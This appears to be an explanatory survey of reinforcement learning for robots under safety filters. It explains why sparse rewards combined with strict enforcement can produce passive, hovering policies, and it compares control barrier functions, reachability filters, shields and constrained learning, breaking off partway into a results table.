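# Safety filters, sparse rewards and policies that learn to do nothing

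## Safety filters, sparse rewards and passive policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Robotics researchers use it to train controllers for robot arms, drones and walking robots. An untrained controller tries dangerous actions as readily as useful ones, so researchers often place a safety filter between it and the motors. The filter checks each action before the robot executes it and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. A robot trained with such a filter may stay safe but never learn its task.

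A hypothetical robot arm is trained with rewards to pick up a sponge and put it in a basket, with an obstacle in between. It earns one point when the sponge lands in the basket and nothing otherwise. A safety filter stops the arm whenever it nears the obstacle. The arm's early movements are close to random, so it rarely grasps the sponge, and when it does carry the sponge towards the basket, the filter stops it. After thousands of attempts, it has earned no points and hovers over the table. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gave the same task to a real arm, but that arm had learned from human demonstrations rather than from reward.

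### How a policy learns from reward

At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$: for the arm, its joint angles and the positions of sponge, basket and obstacle. It then takes an action $a_t$, such as a small movement of the gripper, and receives a reward $r_t$. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. In current practice the policy is usually a neural network, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. Training looks for the weights with the highest expected discounted return:

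$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point the arm earns at step 200 is worth about 0.13 points at the start.

Policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, improve the weights in small steps, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla J(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The agent can estimate the gradient from its own attempts without any model of the physics, as Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in their tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*. The simplest estimator, REINFORCE, uses returns as its learning signal, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it together with the baselines that make it usable in practice. It averages the following quantity over many attempts:

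$$\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(G_t - b(s_t)\big).$$

Here $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards and $b(s_t)$ is the baseline, an estimate of the usual return from that state. The first factor is the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely. The bracketed term determines how far the weights move along that direction and whether the move makes the action more or less likely.

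Suppose the arm makes ten attempts and one succeeds. Ignoring discounting, the average return is 0.1, so the actions in the successful attempt get a weight of +0.9 and those in the other nine get −0.1. If all ten fail, every weight is zero and the policy does not change, however close some attempts came, because the update depends on differences in reward between attempts. Algorithms that estimate the value of each action instead of adjusting the policy directly have the same limit, since estimates based only on zero rewards give no reason to prefer one action to another.

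The first success therefore has to come from exploration, in which the agent tries actions without knowing whether they are good. In one simple scheme, the agent takes a random action with a small probability and otherwise follows its current policy. Random actions work badly for tasks with several stages. The arm must reach the sponge, grasp it, carry it and release it over the basket. If it completes each stage by luck one time in ten, it completes all four once in 10,000 attempts, and a filter that stops it partway makes success even rarer.

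### Sparse and dense reward

The arm's single point is a sparse reward, which arrives only on completing the task. A dense reward arrives at most steps. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated wheeled robot on a navigation task with a dense reward. At each step the robot earned reward in proportion to how much closer it had moved to the goal, and it received a bonus on arrival. Two failed attempts then usually differ in return, so the learner can tell which was better. Adding intermediate rewards to guide a learner towards the final one is called reward shaping.

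Standard algorithms can fail when rewards are sparse. In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026), two widely used algorithms, PPO and SAC, never succeeded on a task called Unlock. The paper's method, which trains on a graded measure of how nearly the robot has met a formal specification of the task, succeeded 87.67% of the time. Filtering does not always slow learning. Schoellig and colleagues trained an agent to swing up a pole on a moving cart, and it reached high returns after fewer interactions with a filter that kept the cart inside fixed limits than without one. The reward was dense, however, so the result does not show how a filter affects learning when the reward is sparse.

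### What a safety filter does

Formally, a safety filter is a map $\phi$ that takes the current state and the proposed action and returns the action that the robot executes:

$$a^{\text{exec}} = \phi(s, a).$$

A filter overrides the learner when the executed action differs from the proposed one. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that decides whether a proposed action is safe, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that produces the replacement action. For the learner, the filter is part of the environment. Proposals that the filter turns into the same executed action have the same consequences and earn the same reward, so overrides can erase differences that learning depends on.

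The monitor has to check whether the robot can still avoid a collision, not just whether it is touching anything now. A car one metre from a wall has not collided, but at high speed no braking or steering will prevent a collision. Filters therefore work with a safe set, which is a set of states from which some sequence of actions lets the system avoid failure indefinitely. Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect if it keeps the system inside the largest such set and blocks only actions that would take the system out of it. Real filters approximate this, and a filter is called permissive if it blocks few safe actions.

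**Control barrier functions.** The designer writes down a function $h(s)$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, for example the distance to the obstacle minus a margin. The filter then limits how fast $h$ may fall. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard form, a small quadratic programme that the robot solves at every control step:

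$$\phi(s,a) = \arg\min_{u}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - a\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(s)^\top\big[f(s) + g(s)u\big] \ge -\alpha(h(s)).$$

The term $f(s)$ describes how the state changes on its own, and $g(s)u$ describes how the action changes it. The function $\alpha$ (not a step size here) is increasing, with $\alpha(0) = 0$. If the margin is 5 cm and $\alpha(h) = 2h$ per second, the arm may approach the obstacle at up to 40 cm/s when it is 25 cm away. At 10 cm the limit is 10 cm/s, and at 5 cm the arm may not approach at all.

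This programme can produce hovering even when it is designed correctly. If the policy proposes a movement straight at the obstacle, the nearest permitted movement is a slower one in the same direction. The programme adds no sideways component, because that would take the action further from the proposal. The arm creeps up to the margin and stops there, and any detour has to come from the policy.

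**Reachability-based filters.** These start from the question of how badly things could still go under the best possible evasion. Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance to failure, negative once failure has occurred. The safety value of a state is the closest approach to failure when all later actions aim at avoiding it:

$$V(s) = \sup_{\text{actions}}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t).$$

States with $V(s) \ge 0$ make up the largest possible safe set. The filter passes a proposed action if the next state still has a non-negative value, and otherwise substitutes the evasive action that maximises safety. In principle this is the least restrictive design, but Wang and colleagues note that if the policy keeps driving towards the boundary, the filter switches on and off and the robot chatters. $V$ is also hard to compute, because the standard method solves for it on a grid whose size grows exponentially with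 the number of state variables. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous dimensions and trained neural networks to approximate $V$ instead, which loses the formal guarantee when the filter relies on the learned value alone.

**Predictive filters.** Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, avoid computing the full safe set. At each step their filter searches for a backup plan of $N$ actions that begins as close as possible to the proposed action and ends in a small region $\mathcal{S}_f$ already known to be safe:

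$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - a\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{i+1} = f(s_i,u_i),\quad s_i, u_i \text{ within limits},\quad s_N \in \mathcal{S}_f.$$

In this formula, $f$ predicts the next state from the current state and action. If a plan exists that starts with the proposed action, the filter leaves the action unchanged. If the search finds no plan at all, the robot follows the plan it found earlier. The safe region is often a state of rest. For example, Oh and colleagues' filter for a wheeled robot simulated trajectories and used coming to a stop as the known safe ending.

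**Shields.** For systems with finitely many states and actions, such as a grid world, designers can compute the risk of every action in advance. The idea entered reinforcement learning with *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which derives a shield from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually hold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of a later violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. A pre-shield offers the agent only the actions below a threshold $\delta$:

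$$\sigma_{\text{pre}}(s) = \{a : \text{risk}(s,a) \le \delta\}.$$

A post-shield lets the agent choose any action, then replaces that action if its risk exceeds $\delta$. The user picks the replacement, and Pranger and Könighofer mention doing nothing and braking as simple options. With such a fallback, the agent is inactive during every override, so frequent overrides leave it inactive much of the time. Shields also need a model of which actions are unsafe in which states, and a model that labels too many actions unsafe will rule out useful ones.

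### Penalties and constraints instead of filters

Designers can also change the agent's objective rather than its actions. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from the reward, which becomes $r(s,a) - \beta\,c(s,a)$, where $c$ measures safety violations and $\beta$ is a weight. Choosing $\beta$ is difficult because, as Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) observe in *FAITH*, a small weight can permit violations while a large one can make the policy conservative.

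Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the fixed weight with a budget $d$ on expected cost:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d.$$

Many algorithms for this problem adjust the penalty weight during training, raising it while the agent exceeds the budget and lowering it otherwise. The budget applies to an average, so if each collision counts as 1 and $d = 0.1$, an arm that collides once in every ten attempts meets the constraint. That may be acceptable for a sponge but would not be for a surgical robot, which is the main argument for a filter, since it has to approve every action. An arm that never moves meets the constraint however small the budget is.

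The approaches also differ in how safety affects training. With a penalty or a budget, the safety and task objectives both affect the policy's weights, and they can conflict. A filter leaves the task reward unchanged and changes only the actions the robot carries out. According to *CBF-RL* (2025), the policy may therefore never learn the constraint, so the filter has to stay in place after training.

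If the hovering arm receives only zeros, the reward does not push it towards stillness. It keeps its aimless early movements, and the filter holds it back. With a penalty for collisions, or even a small one for energy use, attempts begin to differ in return, but only because some are penalised more than others, so the update favours moving less.

### Passive policies and how to measure them

A passive policy is one that seldom breaks a safety rule and seldom makes progress on the task, whatever the cause. This definition matches an old distinction in computer science between safety, which means that bad things do not happen, and liveness, which means that good things eventually do. Ames and colleagues trace the distinction to Leslie Lamport's work of 1977. A motionless arm is perfectly safe but has no liveness. The filters described above enforce only safety.

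Four measures are enough to recognise a passive policy. The violation rate is the share of attempts with at least one safety violation. The success rate is the share of attempts that complete the task, and the safe success rate is the share that complete it without a violation. Distance travelled is the length of the path the robot or its gripper covers in an attempt.

Suppose an arm completes 12 of 20 attempts and hits the obstacle in 5 of those 12 and in 3 of the failures. Its success rate is 60%, its violation rate is 40% and its safe success rate is 35%. An arm that only hovers scores zero on all three, so it is better by violation rate and worse by the other two. The safe success rate is the most useful single figure, but it can't distinguish an arm that tries and fails from one that doesn't try. Measuring distance travelled helps distinguish them, although a robot chattering against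 its safety filter can travel far without making progress on the task.

The passive outcome has four possible explanations. Strict enforcement may itself be the cause, because a learner that can never act near danger may never get past it to the reward. The problem may instead be limited to filters that block safe actions along with unsafe ones, since Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not reduce eventual performance. The learner may lack examples of success, as Huang and colleagues' arm did after its filter pushed it into positions that its demonstrations barely covered. Or the reward may be badly designed, giving no credit for progress, so that staying still is the best-scoring behaviour the learner can find.

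## The case that strong safety enforcement causes inaction

The most direct explanation for why a robot hovers is that its safety mechanism works as intended and makes it passive as a side effect. On this view, enforcement blocks actions that would have taught the robot its task. The robot loses information and misses successes, and is left with a penalty it can reliably avoid only by staying still. The proposed remedy is to enforce less strictly while the robot is learning.

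### From blocked actions to standing still

Blocking actions shrinks the part of the environment that a learner can reach. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) notes that shields that forbid all safety violations often limit exploration, and that in some settings no policy can satisfy them. The restriction does the most harm when the learner has to pass a danger to reach the reward. In the earlier example, the arm has to carry its sponge past an obstacle. A filter with a wide margin can close that route and still leave the arm free to move over the rest of the table, where it can earn no reward.

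Near the blocked region, each attempt also yields less information, because the filter turns many different proposals into the same executed action. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They study filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, as the control barrier function programme does. Let $a_b$ be an action on the boundary of the set of safe actions, and let $n$ point straight out of that set. Then

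$$\phi(s,\, a_b + \zeta n) = a_b \quad \text{for every } \zeta > 0.$$

If the safety filter limits an arm to 10 cm/s near an obstacle, the arm moves at that speed whether the policy proposes 15, 30 or 60 cm/s straight ahead. The expected return is therefore the same for all three proposals, and the learner gets no signal to raise or lower the proposed speed above the limit.

Markgraf and colleagues illustrated the effect with a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. They fixed one state, trained a critic (a network that estimates the return of each action) and updated the policy 50 times. Without a filter, the policy settled on the best action, which was safe. With the filter, it settled on an unsafe action, which the filter replaced with one that was still not the best available.

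Aliasing is worse when designers build the filter into the policy and compute gradients through it. The learning signal then contains the factor $\partial \phi / \partial a$, which measures how much the executed action changes when the proposal changes. This factor is zero in the outward direction. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a loss of information, and Markgraf and colleagues saw several training runs of this type fail to converge. They saw no such failures when the filter was part of the environment, probably because a real critic is imperfect and its errors leave some slope in the flat region. The flatness also affects only the outward direction. A sideways proposal still produces a different movement, so a learner that happens to try a detour can learn from it. Aliasing therefore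 hinders learning but does not explain a complete standstill by itself.

With a sparse reward, the two effects together can mean that the learner never samples a success. Returns of zero alone would leave it wandering, and the push towards stillness comes from a charge for overrides or violations. Designers often add one precisely to counter aliasing. In the version that Markgraf and colleagues describe as common, the charge grows with the size of the correction:

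$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - w\,\lVert a - \phi(s,a) \rVert^2.$$

The penalty restores a gradient where aliasing had removed it, but it also changes the learner's objective. A policy can avoid the penalty by moving safely to the goal or by not moving at all. An untrained learner is very unlikely to find the safe route by chance, but it can learn to stay still simply by moving less. If no attempt ever succeeds, the learner is in the inaction trap, where doing nothing scores best because penalties are the only usable learning signal.

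### A corridor of ten cells

A small calculation shows how quickly these effects add up. A robot earns one point for reaching a goal ten cells away, and it has ten steps, so it must advance at every step. An untrained learner advances with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays where it is. It succeeds with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}024}.$$

Suppose that three of the cells are narrow and that a cautious filter there passes only forward movements close to the centre line. One in five of the learner's forward movements qualifies, so its chance of advancing in a narrow cell drops from 1/2 to 1/10. The probability of success becomes

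$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{7}\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^{3} = \frac{1}{128{,}000}.$$

In 10,000 attempts, the unfiltered learner is almost certain to succeed at least once. The filtered learner has a chance of about 7.5%.

Now the designers add a penalty of 0.01 per override, and the filter overrides the learner once per attempt. If $p$ is the probability of success, acting has an expected return of $p - 0.01$ and standing still has a return of zero. Acting is better only if $p$ exceeds 1%, which is 1,280 times the learner's actual success rate. Over 128,000 attempts, the learner can expect to gain one point from success and lose 1,280 points to penalties.

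A robot that always kept to the centre line of this corridor would earn the full point and trigger no overrides, so it would do better than one that stood still. But the learner improves in small steps from its current behaviour, and in nearly every attempt its penalty would have been smaller if it had moved forward less. Each step towards moving less also makes success rarer. If training halves the probability of advancing in every cell, success becomes 1,024 times less likely.

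The example depends heavily on its time limit. With 100 steps instead of ten, the filtered learner would need 44 steps on average and the unfiltered one 20, so both would nearly always finish. The filtered learner would trigger about 12 overrides and lose 0.12 of its point, so acting would still earn far more than standing still. The argument is strongest for tasks in which the robot can't make up for a blocked step, for instance because time is short or because a blocked movement makes it drop what it is carrying.

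Experiments with penalties also gave mixed results. Markgraf and colleagues tried four values of $w$ between 0.1 and 2. With one standard algorithm, the best value clearly improved returns on two balancing tasks, where the safe states are also the ones the controller is trying to reach. On a navigation task, where the shortest safe path runs close to obstacles, the penalty slightly lowered returns. Larger values could also badly damage performance on one of the balancing tasks, a pendulum. A penalty is therefore most likely to help when staying safe also helps the controller complete the task, which is not the case in the corridor.

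### Learners that stay safe and do not solve the task

The best evidence that strictness can produce passivity comes from constrained learners with a violation budget of zero. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) compares an algorithm of the same name with ten others by training simulated robots in Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark with tasks such as reaching a goal without touching hazards or moving forward without exceeding a speed limit. Two of the ten, CPO and C-TRPO, try to keep every update within the safety limit. When they cannot, they switch to a recovery phase that reduces violations and ignores the task reward.

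The table gives each algorithm's average return and its share of episodes without a violation. The average return counts any episode that contains a violation as zero.

| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Goal | −0.73; 82% | −1.9; 89% | 1.4; 66% |
| Point Goal | −1.3; 86% | −2.2; 88% | 1.6; 68% |
| Swimmer Velocity | −3.8; 99% | −18; 97% | 48; 98% |
| Hopper Velocity | 880; 100% | 4.2; 100% | 860; 100% |

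On the two Goal tasks, CPO and C-TRPO had fewer episodes with violations than SB-TRPO but made no useful progress. The reward there is dense and depends on movement relative to the goal, so a motionless robot would score about zero, and a negative return means the robot tended to move away. In videos of Car Goal, Wagner and colleagues saw CPO and C-TRPO robots avoid the area containing the goal and the hazards. On Swimmer Velocity, the robots sometimes swam backwards or stayed in place. On Hopper Velocity, however, CPO did as well as SB-TRPO.

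Wagner and colleagues explain the failure with a two-state problem. The reward lies in the second state, where one action risks a violation and another is safe. The best policy goes to the second state and takes the safe action. Suppose an untrained agent goes there half the time. As long as it still sometimes takes the risky action, going there more often raises the expected cost, so CPO never increases the probability of going. In effect, the algorithm learns to avoid the second state before it can learn to act safely there. The agent's return can therefore never exceed half of what the best policy earns, even though that policy is perfectly safe.

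Algorithms that adjust a penalty weight during training have a related problem. With a violation budget of zero, the weight can only rise, because no agent can have fewer than zero violations. One such algorithm, TRPO-Lagrangian, avoided violations in 79% of Point Goal episodes but had an average return of just 0.09.

Wagner and colleagues also raised the permitted cost from zero to 15 while keeping the algorithms, tasks and the rest of the training the same. On Point Goal, C-TRPO's return rose from −2.2 to 1.2, while its share of violation-free episodes fell from 88% to 66%. CPO's return rose from −1.3 to 0.29, and its share of violation-free episodes fell from 86% to 69%. Because only the permitted cost changed, these results strongly support the view that strictness caused the inaction. However, TRPO-Lagrangian's return on the same task fell slightly, to −0.18.

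SB-TRPO also aims at zero violations, but each update has to achieve only a fixed fraction, 75% in the main experiments, of the largest reduction in cost available at that step. The rest of the update can serve the task. With this change, the average return was positive on all seven tasks tested. A strict target therefore does not have to produce a passive policy. Passivity comes from algorithms that put safety ahead of the task at every step of learning. It also did not make the robots fully safe, since C-TRPO still had violations in 11% of Car Goal episodes.

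*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides* (Daoudi, Robu and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found much the same with a plain penalty, a reward of −1,000 for entering a forbidden area or hitting an obstacle. One task was to swing up a pole on a moving cart without leaving a stretch of track, and another was to steer a ball to a target past five obstacles. In both, the standard algorithm SAC became passive, avoiding the catastrophic states but not solving the task. On a third task, following a circle between two barriers, SAC solved the task but entered the forbidden area on the way.

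### Stalling without any learning

Enforcement can also stop a robot that does not learn. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, built a filter that takes its safety rule as a sentence, such as an instruction to avoid a milk box. They applied it to simple scripted controllers that moved a simulated robot arm straight towards its target and ignored obstacles. When the filter rejected a route, the controller kept proposing it and was rejected each time, so the arm tended to jitter in front of the obstacle and fail. Tabbara and colleagues call this an inherent limitation of this type of filter.

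Filtering greatly reduced task performance. In Safe Grab, where the arm had to place a block in a goal region, the controller succeeded every time without a filter, 60% of the time with a filter that knew the exact positions of the objects, and 40% of the time with one that relied on camera images. In Safe Wipe, where the arm had to wipe dirt off a table, the share of dirt it removed fell from 62% without a filter to about 9% with exact positions and about 6% with camera images. The filter with exact positions overrode the controller in fewer than 9% of time steps in Safe Grab, but a few overrides are enough to have this effect if they all occur at the one place the robot has to pass.

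The filters did not prevent every collision either. With camera images, the arm collided with a forbidden object in 46% of Safe Grab episodes and 72% of Safe Wipe episodes, compared with 76% and 84% without a filter. When two obstacles stood close together, the filter sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other.

The drop in success also overstates how much the filter hurt performance, because Tabbara and colleagues counted an episode as successful even if the arm hit something. Without a filter, every Safe Grab episode succeeded and 76% included a collision, so the safe success rate was 24%. With the filter and exact positions, 60% of episodes succeeded and 46% included a collision. The safe success rate could then be anywhere from 14% to 54%, depending on how many of the successful episodes included a collision, so the filter may have more than doubled it or nearly halved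 it.

These results show how a filter can hold a robot in front of an obstacle, but they come from scripted controllers, which can never learn to go round it. A policy trained with the filter in place might learn to do so. Walter and colleagues give this as a reason to use safeguards during training. A policy trained without a filter may come to rely on unsafe actions, then fail when a filter removes them because it has learned no alternative. This counts against the simplest form of the remedy, training without a filter and adding one at the end.

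### Filters during training

Most of the evidence for this view comes from settings unlike the one it is meant to explain. Wagner and colleagues used a dense reward and no filter, and allowed violations during training. The passive learners in Daoudi and colleagues' study faced a penalty, but nothing blocked their actions. Tabbara and colleagues tested filters on controllers that had finished learning.

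Learners often did better when researchers overrode them during training. Daoudi and colleagues also tested learners with a scripted emergency controller that took over near danger. They scored each learner by its average performance throughout training, on a scale where 1 means matching the best result from the start. On the cart task, the standard learner scored 0.01 and the one with the emergency controller 0.69. On the obstacle task, the scores were −0.29 and 0.43. The emergency controller was strict. The cart could safely move 1.9 units from the centre of the track, but the controller pushed it back at full force once it was more than 0.2 units away. A variant that could gradually adjust the emergency controller's actions scored higher still, at 0.82 and 0.71, so the strict version did hold the learner back to some extent.

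Jansen and colleagues found a similar benefit in the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze and loses if a ghost catches it. Their shield blocked moves that were much riskier than the safest one available. In the smallest maze, the shielded learner won 84% of its training games and the unshielded one 4%. The shield kept the learner in the game longer, which gave it more chances to collect dots. In such tasks, a filter can help the learner reach more of the environment. To guard against stalling, their method weakens the shield when the learner stops making progress and restores the original setting once progress resumes. This is more cautious than removing the filter, because the learner gets extra freedom only when it appears to be stuck.

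The Pac-Man learner also received frequent rewards: 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze. It lost one point per step and 500 for being caught. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the learners with and without the shield both had a win rate of zero over 300 training games, but the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340. If clearing the maze had been the only source of reward, neither learner would have earned any, so even the shielded one would have had no reward to learn from.

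## The case that only over-restrictive filters cause it

A rival explanation is that only mistaken blocking does lasting harm, whereas the previous argument treats blocking as harmful in itself. A filter that stops only dangerous actions takes nothing useful away from the learner, so if a robot hovers, its filter must also be stopping safe actions. Oh and colleagues gave this view its mathematical basis in October 2025 with a theorem about perfect filters. They advise keeping the filter on during training and deployment and using the most permissive one available.

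### What a perfect filter preserves

The theorem needs exact versions of the safe set and the perfect filter. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest safe set, which contains every state from which some policy is certain to avoid failure for ever. Inside it, the safe actions are those that cannot lead out:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a : \Pr(s_{t+1} \in \Omega^* \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a) = 1\}.$$

A perfect filter meets two conditions in every state of $\Omega^*$:

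$$\phi(s,a) \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ for every } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The first condition makes the filter safe and the second makes it permissive. Neither determines which safe action should replace a blocked one.

The filtered decision process is the environment as the learner experiences it, with the filter built in. When the learner proposes $a$, the environment responds as if the proposal had been $\phi(s,a)$, and the reward is $r(s,\phi(s,a))$. Let $V(s)$ be the best expected return from state $s$. In the filtered process it satisfies

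$$V(s) = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)\big] \Big\}.$$

For a policy that has no filter but may use only safe actions, the equation is

$$V(s) = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a\big] \Big\}.$$

A perfect filter outputs only safe actions, and it outputs every safe action the learner proposes. The maxima in the Bellman equations for the filtered and safe problems therefore range over the same set of actions, which makes the two equations identical. Because $\gamma < 1$ and rewards are bounded, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best filtered return equals the best safe return.

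Training is also safe from the first step if every attempt starts inside $\Omega^*$. The filtered process is an ordinary problem with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards, so an algorithm that converges on such problems converges here too. If the learned policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best filtered return, the policy and filter together come within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe return.

The argument limits how much action aliasing can matter in the long run. Aliasing gives several proposed actions the same value, which does not lower the maximum value. A penalty for overrides does not lower it either, because the learner can avoid the penalty by proposing the replacement action.

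An over-restrictive filter, by contrast, also blocks some safe actions, so the maximum is taken over a smaller set and the best possible return may fall. That return is unchanged if the filter never blocks the best route. But if the arm's only route to the basket runs through the filter's margin, the best possible return is zero, and more training can't raise it.

### Tests with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem in Safety Gymnasium with a two-wheel-drive car. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earned more reward for driving faster around a circle and staying closer to the line. It was not allowed to cross a square wall outside the circle.

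The experiments used two approximations of a perfect filter. The value-based filter relied only on a neural network's estimate of safety. The rollout-based filter simulated up to 100 steps ahead to check that the car could still stop safely. The baselines were CPO and an unfiltered SAC learner whose attempts ended at the first violation. Each method had five training runs, and the main comparison covered 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

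The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed fewer than either baseline, but still some, because its estimates contained errors. On Goal, both filtered learners matched or exceeded SAC's final return. CPO's return was much lower after the same number of steps, although it caught up with longer training. On Circle, the learner with the rollout-based filter improved fastest and finished with the highest return, probably because the Circle reward encourages speed near a wall, so many of an unfiltered car's attempts end in crashes.

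These results fit the theorem, but they are weak evidence about a robot that never succeeds. Both rewards were dense, and on Goal the shortest path often missed the obstacles anyway. The experiments also included no deliberately restrictive filter, so they show that a good filter need not hurt performance but don't test whether a bad one causes inaction.

### Learning speed

The theorem describes what a learner can eventually achieve but gives no limit on how long that takes, a question Oh and colleagues leave to future work. They also note that convergence depends on the algorithm's usual conditions, including sufficient coverage of states and actions. An arm that hovers over the table does not cover enough of them. Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor experiment also showed that not every learner finds the best policy in practice.

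The corridor of ten cells shows how much time matters. The earlier calculation left out crashes. Suppose now that in each of the three narrow cells, half of an untrained learner's actions move it forward and half crash it into a wall, which ends the attempt. A perfect filter turns each crash into a lost step. The cautious filter also prevents crashes, but it passes only one in five safe forward movements. The table gives the chance that the learner reaches the goal.

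| Steps allowed | No filter | Perfect filter | Cautious filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0008% |
| 20 | 10% | 59% | 3% |
| 100 | 12.5% | almost 100% | 99% |

With 20 steps, success is almost six times as likely with the perfect filter as with no filter, because the learner can try again after a blocked crash. With the cautious filter, success is less likely than with no filter. With 100 steps, even the cautious filter makes success far more likely. An unfiltered learner has to get through three narrow cells, with an even chance of crashing in each, so extra time can never raise its chance of success above one in eight.

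With only ten steps, the learner has no time to try again, and a perfect filter does not help. If the designers also subtract 0.01 points per override, a learner that triggers one override in every ten attempts loses an average of 0.001 points per attempt, slightly more than the 0.00098 it gains from success. It would then score higher by standing still than by continuing as it is. The learner may therefore fail to find a good policy even though a perfect filter guarantees that one exists.

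### Shielding under sparse reward

Experiments with shields had shown the benefit of a second try several years before the theorem. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trained agents in six grid worlds where they could observe only part of their situation. Building the shield required knowing which transitions were possible, but not their probabilities or rewards.

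In a world called Obstacle, the agent had to cross a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it was. It lost one point per move and 1,000 for entering a trap, and earned 1,000 at the exit. An agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps on average. A learner that starts by moving randomly would therefore see many successes with the shield and very few without it.

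Part of this benefit goes beyond safety, because the shield also blocked moves into dead ends, from which the agent could no longer reach the goal. With those moves blocked, an agent that keeps trying every permitted move will eventually reach it. A filter that only prevents collisions doesn't guarantee this, and even this shield doesn't limit how long it takes. In Evade, where the agent had to reach a door while avoiding a faster robot, a random agent succeeded about 1% of the time without the shield and 8% with it. Training with the shield worked only slightly better there than training without it, because the shield rarely blocked anything and the moves it did block seldom led to a collision.

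Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, found a similar pattern with shields built from the agent's own experience. Their agents crossed slippery grids with pits, earning 100 points at the goal and losing 100 in a pit and 0.5 per step. In one layout, where the direct route ran close to the pits, the shield made almost no difference in the three smallest versions. In the fourth, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 attempts, and unshielded agents after about twice as many. In the two largest, unshielded agents did not reach the goal consistently even after 30,000 attempts. In another layout, where the pits were further from the best route, the shield made little difference at any size.

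A result from Carr and colleagues contradicts the claim that only over-restrictive filters cause inaction. In Avoid, the agent had to cross a grid without being caught by patrolling robots. It lost one point per step and 1,000 if caught, and it earned 1,000 at the goal. An agent with no filter learned to stay in a corner that the patrols could not reach. It scored about −100 by waiting out all 100 steps, while the best policy scored 991. The constrained learners that Wagner and colleagues studied also became passive without a filter.

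### Relaxing thresholds and margins

Even if over-restriction is only one cause, designers can correct it, most simply by accepting more risk. Tappler and colleagues used a shield with a relative threshold, like the Pac-Man shield described earlier. It allowed an action if the chance of avoiding a pit over the next two steps was at least 95% of the best achievable chance, so at least one action always remained. But the standard drops in dangerous places. If the safest action has a 60% chance of avoiding a pit, the shield also allows one with a 57% chance.

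They also had to decide how to treat actions the agent had never tried. The shield treated these as harmless during training, and they proposed treating them as unsafe after training. The stricter rule would have prevented exploration, but the looser one required the agent to fall into some pits before the shield could learn where the danger was.

*SEVI* (2026) limits both the predicted risk of an action and the uncertainty of that prediction, and it sets these limits using 50 successful and 50 failed trial runs before further training begins. Moving both limits up or down by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9% on each of three manipulation tasks. Small adjustments may therefore matter little once the limits are roughly right. But the learner also had 50 successful demonstrations, so the result does not show whether looser limits would help a robot that has never succeeded.

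Control barrier functions have a similar setting, their gain, which was 2 per second in the earlier arm example. With a gain of zero, the filter stops the robot from moving any closer to a boundary. Zhang and colleagues tested several gains on a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk at a commanded speed while keeping out of protected areas. They compared these filters with FAITH, their own learned filter, over 4,096 attempts.

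| Filter | Attempts without a violation | Average return |
|---|---|---|
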